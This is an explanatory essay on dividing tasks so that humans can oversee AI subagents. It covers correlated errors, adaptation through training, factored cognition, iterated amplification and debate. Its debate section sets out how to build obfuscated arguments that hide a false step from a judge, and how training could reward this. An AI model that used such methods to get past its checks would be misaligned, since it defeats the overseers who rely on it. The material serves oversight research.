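# Task decomposition for AI oversight when the subagents adapt

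## What it means to divide a task so that it can be overseen

Task decomposition means splitting a piece of work into parts and giving each part to a separate worker, who may be a person or an AI model. People often do this for speed, but it can also help with oversight, which means checking that AI systems have done what people wanted. Someone who cannot check a whole piece of work, because it is too long or requires expertise they lack, may still be able to check each part. Factored cognition, research in which separate workers answer small pieces of a hard question, is based on this hope.

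Suppose a hospital wants a report on whether a blood-pressure drug damages the kidneys. Nobody there has time to read the four hundred published studies relevant to the question, so three language models do the work. A searcher finds the studies, an analyst takes the figures from them and calculates the size of the risk, and a writer turns the analyst's notes into ten pages for doctors. A pharmacist looks up some of the searcher's studies to check that they exist and concern the drug, redoes some of the analyst's calculations, and compares sentences in the draft with the analyst's notes. Each check takes about an hour, whereas judging the finished report from scratch would take months.

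The pharmacist is the *overseer* and the three models are *subagents*. A fourth model that hands out the work and assembles the results would be the *orchestrator*. The list of studies and the file of notes that pass between the models make up the *interface*, the agreed channel through which the parts are supposed to affect one another. A *decomposition* is the division into subtasks together with the rule for combining the results.

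Checking piece by piece has advantages besides saving time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying and verifying the behaviour of agents built from large language models (LLMs). Two of the systems in the survey have separate checks for different concerns, such as the agent's memory and its use of tools. Their engineers can revise one check without repeating the rest, and can send each concern to a reviewer who specialises in it.

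### Valid decompositions

All of this depends on an inference from the parts to the whole. A decomposition is *valid* if, whenever every part passes its own check, the whole meets its specification, up to a stated error rate ε:

P(the whole fails its specification, given that every part passes its check) ≤ ε

For the drug report, the specification might require that the stated risk be right to within some margin and that the text mention every major study that disagrees. If ε is 2%, at most two in a hundred reports that pass all three checks should violate that specification. This probability is calculated over a set of tasks and for a particular set of subagents, so a division that is valid for drug reports by today's models may fail for legal briefs or for next year's models.

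Two kinds of error count toward the allowance. A check may miss a fault in the part it covers, or every part may be sound but the whole still wrong because of how the parts fit together. The pharmacist cannot estimate how often the second kind occurs from the three checks, however carefully they are done. Estimating it requires cases where the right answer to the whole task is known from another source, such as a drug whose risk a large trial has already settled, and a count of how often a report that passed the checks turns out to be wrong.

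### Assumptions and guarantees

Software engineers encountered the same inference decades ago. A large program may have too many possible states to verify all at once, so engineers verify its components separately. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives the two conditions for this to work: each component satisfies its own specification, and the component specifications together imply the specification of the whole.

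However, a component can usually meet its specification only if the rest of the system behaves suitably. The analyst, for example, cannot get the risk right from invented studies. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, which *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) traces to a 1985 paper by Pnueli, therefore specifies what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. In a chain like the hospital's, the searcher's guarantee (the studies are real, concern the drug, and include the major ones) has to imply what the analyst assumes, and the analyst's guarantee has to imply what the writer assumes. Together, the guarantees have to imply the specification of the drug report.

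A component can keep such a contract and still do harm. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must issue refunds only within an authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. The agent satisfies the contract if, in each of its possible behaviours, either the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. So if the policy service sends invalid data, the agent can pay out any sum without breaking its contract. Assumptions can also be circular. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent must meet its own obligations but may assume that all the others meet theirs, so a single lapse makes every other agent's assumption false.

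Overseers of language models mostly use this reasoning without the proofs. A verified component's guarantee holds for every input its assumption allows, whereas the pharmacist's spot check shows only that the analyst got the sampled sums right. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) extends the method to components that behave partly at random, which is closer to a guarantee that holds "up to a stated error rate". But it requires an explicit model of each component's states and transitions, and nobody has one for a large language model. Dantas and colleagues still list contracts between agents as a direction for research, and the two multi-agent studies in their survey verify the team as if it were one machine.

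### Three kinds of independence

If the assumptions aren't written down, an overseer who checks each part separately relies on the parts being independent. Independence covers three conditions, and the hospital's arrangement can break any of them.

*Information independence* means that parts affect one another only through the interface, and that the messages there mean what the overseer takes them to mean. The first condition fails if the searcher saves its studies in a shared folder and the analyst picks up hints from the file names, which are outside the interface and which the pharmacist never reads. The second fails if the searcher uses the label "high relevance" for studies that found no harm. Every message still passes through the interface, but the pharmacist takes "relevance" at face value and notices nothing odd.

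*Behavioural independence* means that changing how one part works does not change how the other parts work. The analyst's results will differ when it receives different studies, but its method stays the same. If the searcher starts to attach an honest quality score to each study, and the analyst responds by no longer opening the studies with high scores, then the analyst no longer works the way it did when the pharmacist tested it last month, even though nobody has hidden anything and no message has misled anyone.

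*Error independence* means that a mistake by one part does not make a mistake by another more likely. If the analyst and the writer run on the same model, both may mistake a doubling of a tiny risk for a large risk, and the writer will then pass on an error that a different reader might have questioned. Checks are also parts of the system, so a check that runs on the same model may miss the error too.

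A failure of any of these forms of independence is a *hidden dependency* if the overseer's design does not account for it. If the pharmacist knows that the analyst and the writer share a model and tests for shared misreadings, the dependency remains but is no longer hidden. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and several of the failure modes they list fit this scheme. Agents that misread one another's messages lack information independence. Agents that drop their own judgement to conform with the group lack behavioural independence, and agents built on similar models, which fail on the same inputs, lack error independence.

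Error independence is the easiest of the three to quantify. Suppose work passes through two checks before it reaches the reader, and each check misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of the faults the first missed, so 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of faults get through. If the second check misses 60% of the faults the first missed, 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% get through. Testing each check alone would not reveal the difference, because each misses 100 out of 1,000 faults in both cases. The cases differ in how many of those faults both checks miss, which is 10 in the first and 60 in the second. The second check still reduces the share of faults that get through from 10% to 6%, but an overseer who assumed independence would underestimate that share by a factor of six.

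The best-known test of error independence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, but on 1,255 tests two or more failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the programs' individual failure rates that there would have been about 127 such tests if the programs had failed independently.

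The students were told not to discuss the work, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so contact between the students is a poor explanation. Knight and Leveson suggest instead that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Four of the programs, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. As far as anyone could tell, the experiment had information independence, but it still did not produce error independence.

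AI coding agents do much the same. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs and found 429 joint failures in a million tests, against about 115 expected. This dependence between errors made redundancy less reliable than predicted by theory, but voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios showed no failures at all.

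Model judges look worse. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. (The 60% in the calculation above is a different quantity, the share of one check's misses that the other check repeats.) The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, so upgrading both a worker and its checker may make their errors more alike. Using a different type of check seems more promising. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of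 seven model judges with a signal from a different verification procedure raised the panel's accuracy overall, and by more than ten percentage points on the items where the vote was 4–3.

### How the parts change

Unlike the 27 student programs, which stayed the same from the first test to the last, language models may change. *Adaptation* is a change in a subagent's behaviour, and it can happen in three ways.

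One way subagents adapt is through training, which updates a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If the hospital rewards the analyst and the writer together whenever doctors rate a drug report highly, the analyst may learn to supply figures that let the writer sound confident. This is *joint training*, in which several parts learn from a reward that depends on their combined result. A model is *frozen* if its weights stay fixed while another part trains.

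A model can also adapt through experience within its context, meaning the text and stored notes it works from. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) distinguish this contextual adaptation, in which a language model adjusts to the history of a conversation while its internal parameters stay the same, from the parametric adaptation that training produces. After forty drug reports with the same memory file, the frozen writer may have learned that editing always removes the analyst's caveats, and may leave them out from the start.

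The remaining route is replacement. The searcher's supplier releases a new version that happens to list the newest studies first. The analyst, which gives most attention to the top of the list, then starts to neglect the older trials. Engineers know this problem from ordinary software. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes how software patches that each pass validation can produce unsafe behaviour in combination.

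Some routes are easier for an overseer to notice than others. Training and replacement happen at a definite moment, so someone can repeat the tests afterwards, provided the supplier announces the change. Adaptation in context has no version number and can happen halfway through a task. Written assumptions help in either case. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a structure in which, if a payment provider changes its access policy, one can trace which contracts have proofs that use the old condition. A one-line note that the analyst assumes the major trials come first would help the pharmacist in a similar but simpler way.

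Adaptation can also make a division safer. For example, an analyst that has been sent animal studies by mistake six times may start screening them out, and so catch errors that the check on the searcher misses.

### Never valid, or no longer valid

Oversight of a divided task can fail even when none of the parts has changed. The pharmacist checks that each study on the searcher's list is real and relevant, but nobody checks whether the list is complete. A one-sided list passes, the analyst's sums on it are correct, the writer reports them faithfully, and the hospital gets a misleading answer on the first day.

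Much of the theory about teams of agents concerns failures like this one. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that safety is not compositional, meaning that agents with fixed rules can each be safe alone and unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) contains a related proof in which neither of two agents can reach a forbidden capability alone, but they can by combining what they have. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) attributes failures that persist across model families and sizes to the pattern of interaction, such as the order in which models give their judgements. These results are good reasons to distrust a division that nobody has tested as a whole, but they are not evidence that adaptation breaks a division that used to work, because none of them depends on an agent changing.

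Supporting that claim requires a comparison over time. Suppose that in January 2% of the drug reports that pass all three checks are wrong. The hospital then trains the analyst and the writer together, and by June the figure is 9%, although each stage still passes its check as often as before. A second team with the same division but frozen models works on the same tasks and stays at 2%. Training would then be the likely cause. If the frozen team had also risen to 9%, the likely cause would be harder tasks. If the figure had already been 9% in January, the division would never have been valid at 2%.

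The remedies also differ. Keeping the models frozen, or repeating the whole-report tests after each round of training, would guard against what happened in June, but neither would add the missing check on whether the searcher's list is complete.

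## Factored cognition, first with people and then with trained models

Ought, a non-profit research lab, proposed factored cognition as a way to make machine reasoning explicit enough for people to supervise. The term refers to mechanisms that break sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", a definition that the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, dates to 2018.

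Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also gets 15 minutes of its own time, but you see its answer at once. If every copy can delegate to 100 more copies, two levels of delegation give you 10,100 helpers. Ought wanted to know which tasks, if any, would remain impossible no matter how many levels you added.

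In Ought's early design, each question had its own workspace, where one person could take notes, ask subquestions and write an answer. Nothing entered the workspace except the question and the answers to its subquestions, so nobody could act on knowledge that was missing from the written record. This design largely guarantees the first half of information independence. The 15-minute limit on each person's work also helps with behavioural independence, because people have hardly any time to pick up their colleagues' habits. But neither measure makes errors independent, since everyone who reads a misleading question may make the same mistake.

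### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument that none of them saw whole. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true (a probability of 90% or more) or clearly false (10% or less). The expert then argued for the claim, whether true or false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

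Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely its conclusion was given the evidence shown. At least four people judged every step. The claim passed only if all its steps passed, so one weak step was enough to sink it. (In debate, a related method, the judge usually sees the whole exchange.)

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. With the full arguments, which had about four steps each, the best scoring rule passed 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, so about 9% of the claims that passed every check were false. The 9% figure is based on only 11 claims, and Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the data.

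That rule passed a step if almost all the judges put it above 23%, so nearly any judge could veto a step. A more ordinary rule, which required roughly three-quarters of the judges to put the step above 50%, passed half of the true claims, but about four in ten of the claims it passed were false. The judges disagreed a lot, but they also shared a bias toward believing the steps. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including steps that argued for something false. Averaging the estimates of more judges reduces the effect of disagreement but not of a shared bias, which is probably why a near-veto worked better.

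Under the ordinary rule, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quoted passages, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers, but meant immature people in their twenties. The clues to their age, such as one activist being a college graduate, were spread through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200. Ought describes the pattern as a claim S that looks likely given the quotation q alone but very unlikely given the whole text t.

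P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Other mistakes arose when subclaims were combined. One expert claimed that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its politics. The rebutter could see this gap but could not point it out, because a rebuttal had to consist of quotations.

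The method also rejected 12 true claims. In half of these cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, such as a paragraph that conveys admiration for a film without any single sentence expressing it.

Ought had so few participants that many of them judged more than one step of the same argument, which could let knowledge from one step affect judgements of another. Ought knew about this dependency, which it called "information contamination". It scheduled people to avoid the problem and threw out judgements from participants who reported it. The participants also had little opportunity to adapt, so the errors mostly came from the way the task was divided, or from how people first carried it out.

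The experiment left open whether dividing further helps. Arguments with quotations but no subclaims did nearly as well (9 true and 2 false claims passed), even though some judges of the longer arguments saw more text. Ought hoped that trees five levels deep would do better, but its list of work on factored cognition ends in September 2022, with a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine calls to language models. In the tutorial, Ought kept the 2018 definition and recommended decomposition as a way to supervise the steps of a model's reasoning instead of only its results. By June 2023, according to *What is Ought's research agenda?*, the lab was pursuing this through Elicit, an AI research assistant.

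### Iterated amplification

Ought's thought experiment requires an enormous number of people. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, replaced the helpers with copies of a model that is still in training. Their method, iterated amplification, involves a person H and a model X, and runs four processes side by side:

1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion, which a copy of X answers. After a fixed number of subquestions H writes an overall answer A. The person together with the copies is called Amplify^H(X).
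2. A second model, H′, learns from records of these sessions to imitate H, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. H′ takes the person's place and, again with copies of X, answers many more questions. This produces a large supply of pairs (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs, so that it learns to give A directly when it sees Q. The improved X then answers the subquestions that H and H′ ask.

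In one of their test problems, for example, the task is to find where item x ends up after a fixed shuffle σ of 64 items is repeated 32 times. H first asks where x is after 16 shuffles, then asks where the item in that position goes after another 16.

σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x))

At first X answers at random, but H can look up the effect of a single shuffle and so can answer questions about two or three shuffles without X's help. Once X has learned those answers, H can use them to handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on. Five rounds cover every number up to 63, without anyone giving X the correct answer to a hard question.

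Each copy of X has to answer its subquestion without seeing the others, which gives the subquestions information independence. Christiano and colleagues built this into the network by leaving out the mechanism that would have let questions influence one another, because they "ought to be independent". However, to save time, X processes the background material once and reuses the result for every subquestion, so all the copies share any error it makes about the shuffle.

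Retraining rules out behavioural independence. All the subagents run on the same weights, so an update prompted by questions about four shuffles may change the answers about sixteen. The update also affects H′, which has learned to combine answers of a certain quality and now receives better or simply different ones. Christiano and colleagues expected this, so they kept retraining H′ throughout. To produce training answers, they also used an average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches instead of the newest weights, which seemed to make early runs more stable.

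Errors are the most worrying part, because a wrong answer from X can become part of A, which X then trains on, so a mistake could reinforce itself. Two things worked against this in these experiments. The simplest questions, such as the effect of one shuffle, always received the correct answer from outside. H could also return a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, as when the first step X named on the shortest path through a network wasn't connected to the starting point.

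The method worked on all five problems that Christiano and colleagues tried. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples. X was always a little less accurate than the system it imitated. That system, in turn, was a little less accurate on questions of one depth than X was on questions one level easier, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. But these losses were small enough for learning to continue. Decomposition therefore worked in this case even though the subagents changed constantly as they trained on answers they had helped to produce.

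However, the conditions were very favourable. The problems had exact answers, and H was a short program, rather than a person, that already contained the right way to divide each problem. Christiano and colleagues say that this gives no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

Training also discards the decomposition. The finished X answers in one go, perhaps by a method quite unlike H's, so someone who checked every subanswer during training has not checked how X reaches its own answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant with an extra safeguard, in which the person and the current model together inspect the model in training whenever the target it imitates changes, which amounts to repeating the tests after every replacement.

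The idea has since spread to work on models that train themselves. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on models that supply their own rewards, cites both iterated amplification and LADDER, a 2025 method for improving language models by recursively decomposing problems. When a model rewards itself, it provides the judgement that Christiano and colleagues wanted a person to provide.

### Summaries of summaries

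OpenAI ran the first large test on a task with no exact answer. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. They describe the work as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. A person took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single step of the divided task.

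A simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. An average book had about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, usually with two more levels above. One model wrote all the summaries. When it summarised a passage, it also saw the summaries of earlier passages, so the parts influenced one another, but through a channel that Wu and colleagues had designed and could read.

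Wu and colleagues trained the model from the bottom of the tree up, starting with only the passages at the start of a book. People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then chose the better of two summaries by the model, which provided a signal for reinforcement learning. When the passage summaries looked reasonable, Wu and colleagues added the first summary one level up, and later the whole tree. The model was rewarded for each summary separately, and no reward passed between levels. It therefore got no reward for writing passage summaries that made the summary above them easier to write, as it might have under joint training.

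Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Raters sometimes gave human summaries these scores too, but the model's average was still well below the human average. The model also beat earlier systems on an existing collection of book summaries. This was a strong result in 2021 for a method whose trainers mostly hadn't read the books.

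Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level of summary to the next. The human evaluators compared each summary only with the text it summarized, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary counted as good. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model reported a marriage proposal. Themes that build up through many small details could also be lost, because no single detail was important enough to include in the first round of summaries.

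Those failures were there from the start, but Wu and colleagues also identified a problem that training creates. Whenever the model learned to write different passage summaries, the higher levels received inputs unlike the ones they had trained on. This effect, called *auto-induced distributional shift*, is worst near the top of the tree. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much damage it did, but they noticed that further training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. The shift could plausibly cause failures when subagents adapt, but in this study the benefit of better inputs seems to have outweighed it, at least at the lowest levels.

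Training on the upper levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the opening section of books did about as well as one trained on whole trees, and the last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain the decline and did not rule out a bug or chance. Two of their observations matter for oversight. First, people judging summaries agreed with one another less when the text they were given was less coherent, so the reliability of a check at one level depended on the quality of the work below. Second, the best whole-tree model wrote somewhat worse low-level summaries than the model trained on opening sections, but better higher-level ones. Although the levels were rewarded separately, training on the upper levels still affected behaviour at the lower ones, presumably because every level used the same weights.

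Wu and colleagues thought it would be better to let people consult the original text when a summary looked confusing, but their model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and doing this would have complicated the work. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so a tree of summaries is now more useful for helping a person trace a statement to its source than for helping the model read the book.

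### How errors add up in a tree

Some arithmetic shows why small errors matter so much in these designs. Suppose that a question splits into three, each of those into three again, and so on for four levels. The bottom of the tree has 3⁴ = 81 questions, or leaves. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one wrong leaf is

1 − 0.99⁸¹ ≈ 56%

An obvious remedy is to have three copies of the model answer each yes-or-no leaf and take the majority. A leaf then goes wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong:

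3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With that error rate, the chance of a wrong leaf somewhere in the tree falls to about 2.4%. But this assumes that the three copies make errors independently. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 56%. If one in ten of each copy's errors is shared by all three and the rest are independent, it is about 9.6%, four times what the overseer expected. Whether the extra 162 answers are worth collecting depends on how much the models' errors overlap, which has to be measured.

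Errors shared *across* leaves have a different effect. If all 81 leaves failed on the same 1% of occasions, the tree would contain a wrong leaf only 1% of the time, but then every leaf would be wrong. An overseer therefore needs to know which errors coincide as well as how many do.

The calculation also holds only if one wrong leaf spoils the result, which is true of some trees but not others. If each passage summary had a 1% chance of being wrong, a book with 200 passages would have an 87% chance of at least one bad summary, but many of those mistakes would drop out as the text gets shorter. Under Ought's rule, each extra step makes a true claim more likely to be rejected, because the judges have another chance to reject something sound.

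### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Dividing a question can also make a model's reasoning easier to trust. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps may not be what produced the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether subquestions reduce this problem, using a model from the Claude 1.3 family and 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

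One example question is whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In chain of thought, the ordinary method, the model reasons through the whole problem and then answers. In a second method, the model writes subquestions (what kind of animal is Scooby-Doo, how big is a Great Dane, how big is the pouch?) and answers them all in one continuous text. In the third method, factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. It then sees the collected answers and chooses its final answer.

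| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Effect of cutting the reasoning short (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Effect of inserting mistakes into the reasoning (score) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a bias (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Higher numbers in the second and third rows mean the final answer depends more on the written reasoning. The last row measures how far the model is swayed by influences it typically doesn't mention in its reasoning, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer.

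Most of the increase in the third row comes from the question-and-answer format rather than from separating the contexts. The format alone does not reduce bias, however. In one continuous context, a misleading suggestion lowers accuracy even more than it does with chain of thought. The loss shrinks to 3.6 points only when the subquestions go to separate contexts, where the suggestion is no longer visible. This is direct evidence that enforcing information independence can work as intended. The separation itself lowered accuracy by about four points, but the method still did better than the 79.7% that the model reached without written reasoning.

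In light of the 81-leaf tree, the gain has a drawback, because a final answer that follows the subanswers closely also follows them when they are wrong. This helps an overseer who reads and checks the subanswers but hurts one who doesn't. The bias can also return at the last step, where the model sees the original question again.

EleutherAI, a research group, reported that decomposition let GPT-3 do arithmetic tasks that it otherwise could not do. Neither of these experiments involved training the parts, and neither has a well-known successor that repeats the measurements on the models of 2026. They support decomposition, but only for frozen models on short questions.

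### Wentworth's criticism and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people who hope to solve hard problems this way are ignoring what everyone learns at work. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He was criticising the idealised version of amplification, in which a person with little time delegates to others, who delegate in turn, without limit. Wentworth calls this an infinite bureaucracy. He says that real bureaucracies consist mostly of decent people trying to help, but still work badly because it is hard to coordinate and to design good interfaces between people.

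Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects an owner with legal training to do much better than the pair. He also cites another of Ought's experiments, in which people tackled programming puzzles in relay, each working for a few minutes and leaving notes for the next. One participant reported that people spent their turns catching up and repeating earlier work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

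Another argument is that in a huge tree, the messages that reach the top may be the ones workers are most likely to pass on, whether or not they are true. Some worker will set the task aside and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the reply is persuasive, the next worker will pass it on.

Wentworth's criticism would be just as strong if every model in the tree were frozen, because he argues that most hard problems never had a valid decomposition that people could find. He accepts that some do, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. But he argues that a general strategy for aligning AI would have to divide a great many subproblems, and failing to divide even one could ruin the result.

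Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied that copies of a model differ from office workers in ways that matter. A model trained to do a task need not have a person's other desires. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, but all copies of a model can use a procedure worked out for one of them, so the procedure can be far more elaborate for the same effort. Amplifying a model for 100 rounds, with two subquestions each, would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Shah had also predicted before the relay experiment that participants would probably fail to solve the harder puzzles, so he saw no reason to change his mind when they failed.

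Wentworth accepted the point about procedures and added that if so much depends on it, someone should test it on people. He did not accept the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Another researcher, Wei Dai, objected that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organisations to their members' conflicting interests, which identical and well-meaning copies would not have. Wentworth replied that, in his experience at start-ups of about 20 people, coordination was a problem even though hardly anyone was trying to get credit. Even people who want the same thing struggle to find out how much of a burden a request puts on someone else, or whose work made the difference. Dai was himself sceptical of the infinite tree, but for other reasons.

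Christiano and colleagues had answered part of the criticism before Wentworth made it. They pointed out that amplification doesn't need efficient teamwork. If ten copies together do 10% better than one copy alone, the model has something to learn from, and the next round can start from there. This seems a good reply to the complaint about wasted effort, but it doesn't help with problems where dividing the task destroys what matters, such as the irony in a film review or the invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice*.

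On those problems the evidence so far favours Wentworth, though it comes from small trees and, for the novels, from an old model. The successes don't settle the question, because a tree can reach the right answer only if a good division exists and the workers find it. In both the shuffling problems and the book summaries, a programmer had written the division in advance.

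## Debate, where a trained model chooses the subclaims

In debate, the models choose the subclaims as they argue, so nobody divides the task in advance. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue in front of a human judge. Both models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the model that gave the most useful true information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each is trained only to win. After training, users can take the first answer without running the debate.

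Debate becomes a decomposition when one debater supports its claim with subclaims and its opponent picks one to dispute. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a large range. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half, which together determine the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in two, and so on until the dispute is about a single number. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 splits. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. In Ought's experiment, by contrast, the judges collectively checked every step of an argument.

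This shortcut depends on two assumptions. The first is that a false claim always has either a false subclaim or subclaims that don't support it. Rules can more or less guarantee this by letting the opponent dispute the inference as well as the subclaims. The second is that an honest opponent can find the false subclaim. Irving and colleagues hope that, in general, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but say that only experiments can show where this is true.

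Their main theorem avoids the second assumption by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. With perfect play, a judge limited to fast computations could then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In their only experiment, two agents revealed pixels from images of handwritten digits to a weak classifier. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels.

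### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated, in ordinary language, physics questions too hard for the judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and new rules stopped most of these tricks. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a teammate of that debater who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

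They had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, their term for arguments in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 100 steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one is false. If neither debater can tell which, the honest opponent has to pick one at random. In 99 debates out of 100, the judge will examine a true step and the false conclusion will win. An honest argument whose steps were all true would win all 100 debates, so the judge learns almost nothing from a single debate about which kind of argument this is. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, someone would have to check 95 steps, which is the kind of work debate is meant to avoid.

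The decomposition is still valid, because a judge who checked all 100 steps would catch the error. Debate fails here because it relies on the opponent to choose the one step worth checking.

Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

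Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each one the same way, using new statements. This gives four steps, then eight, and 128 after seven rounds, still with exactly one false. In the physics debates, the subclaims also had to sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct arguments like this for all the physics questions they studied.

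Judges cannot simply distrust long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments can look the same. One honest argument about physics had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater. An expert may sense that the opponent's argument is suspicious, but if this sense comes from having solved many physics problems, it is hard to justify to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano give worked examples rather than success rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They think iterated amplification has the same weakness, since dividing a question may produce subquestions that the model cannot answer.

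Training could make the problem worse. Suppose a debater gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it defends a false answer with an argument whose flaw the opponent can find, it gets about −1. With the 100-step argument, its average reward is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, so it would push the debater toward dividing its arguments this way. This could happen without the model intending to deceive or knowing that its argument was obfuscated. Rules that worked well at the start of training could then let through more and more false answers, although neither the rules nor the judge had changed.

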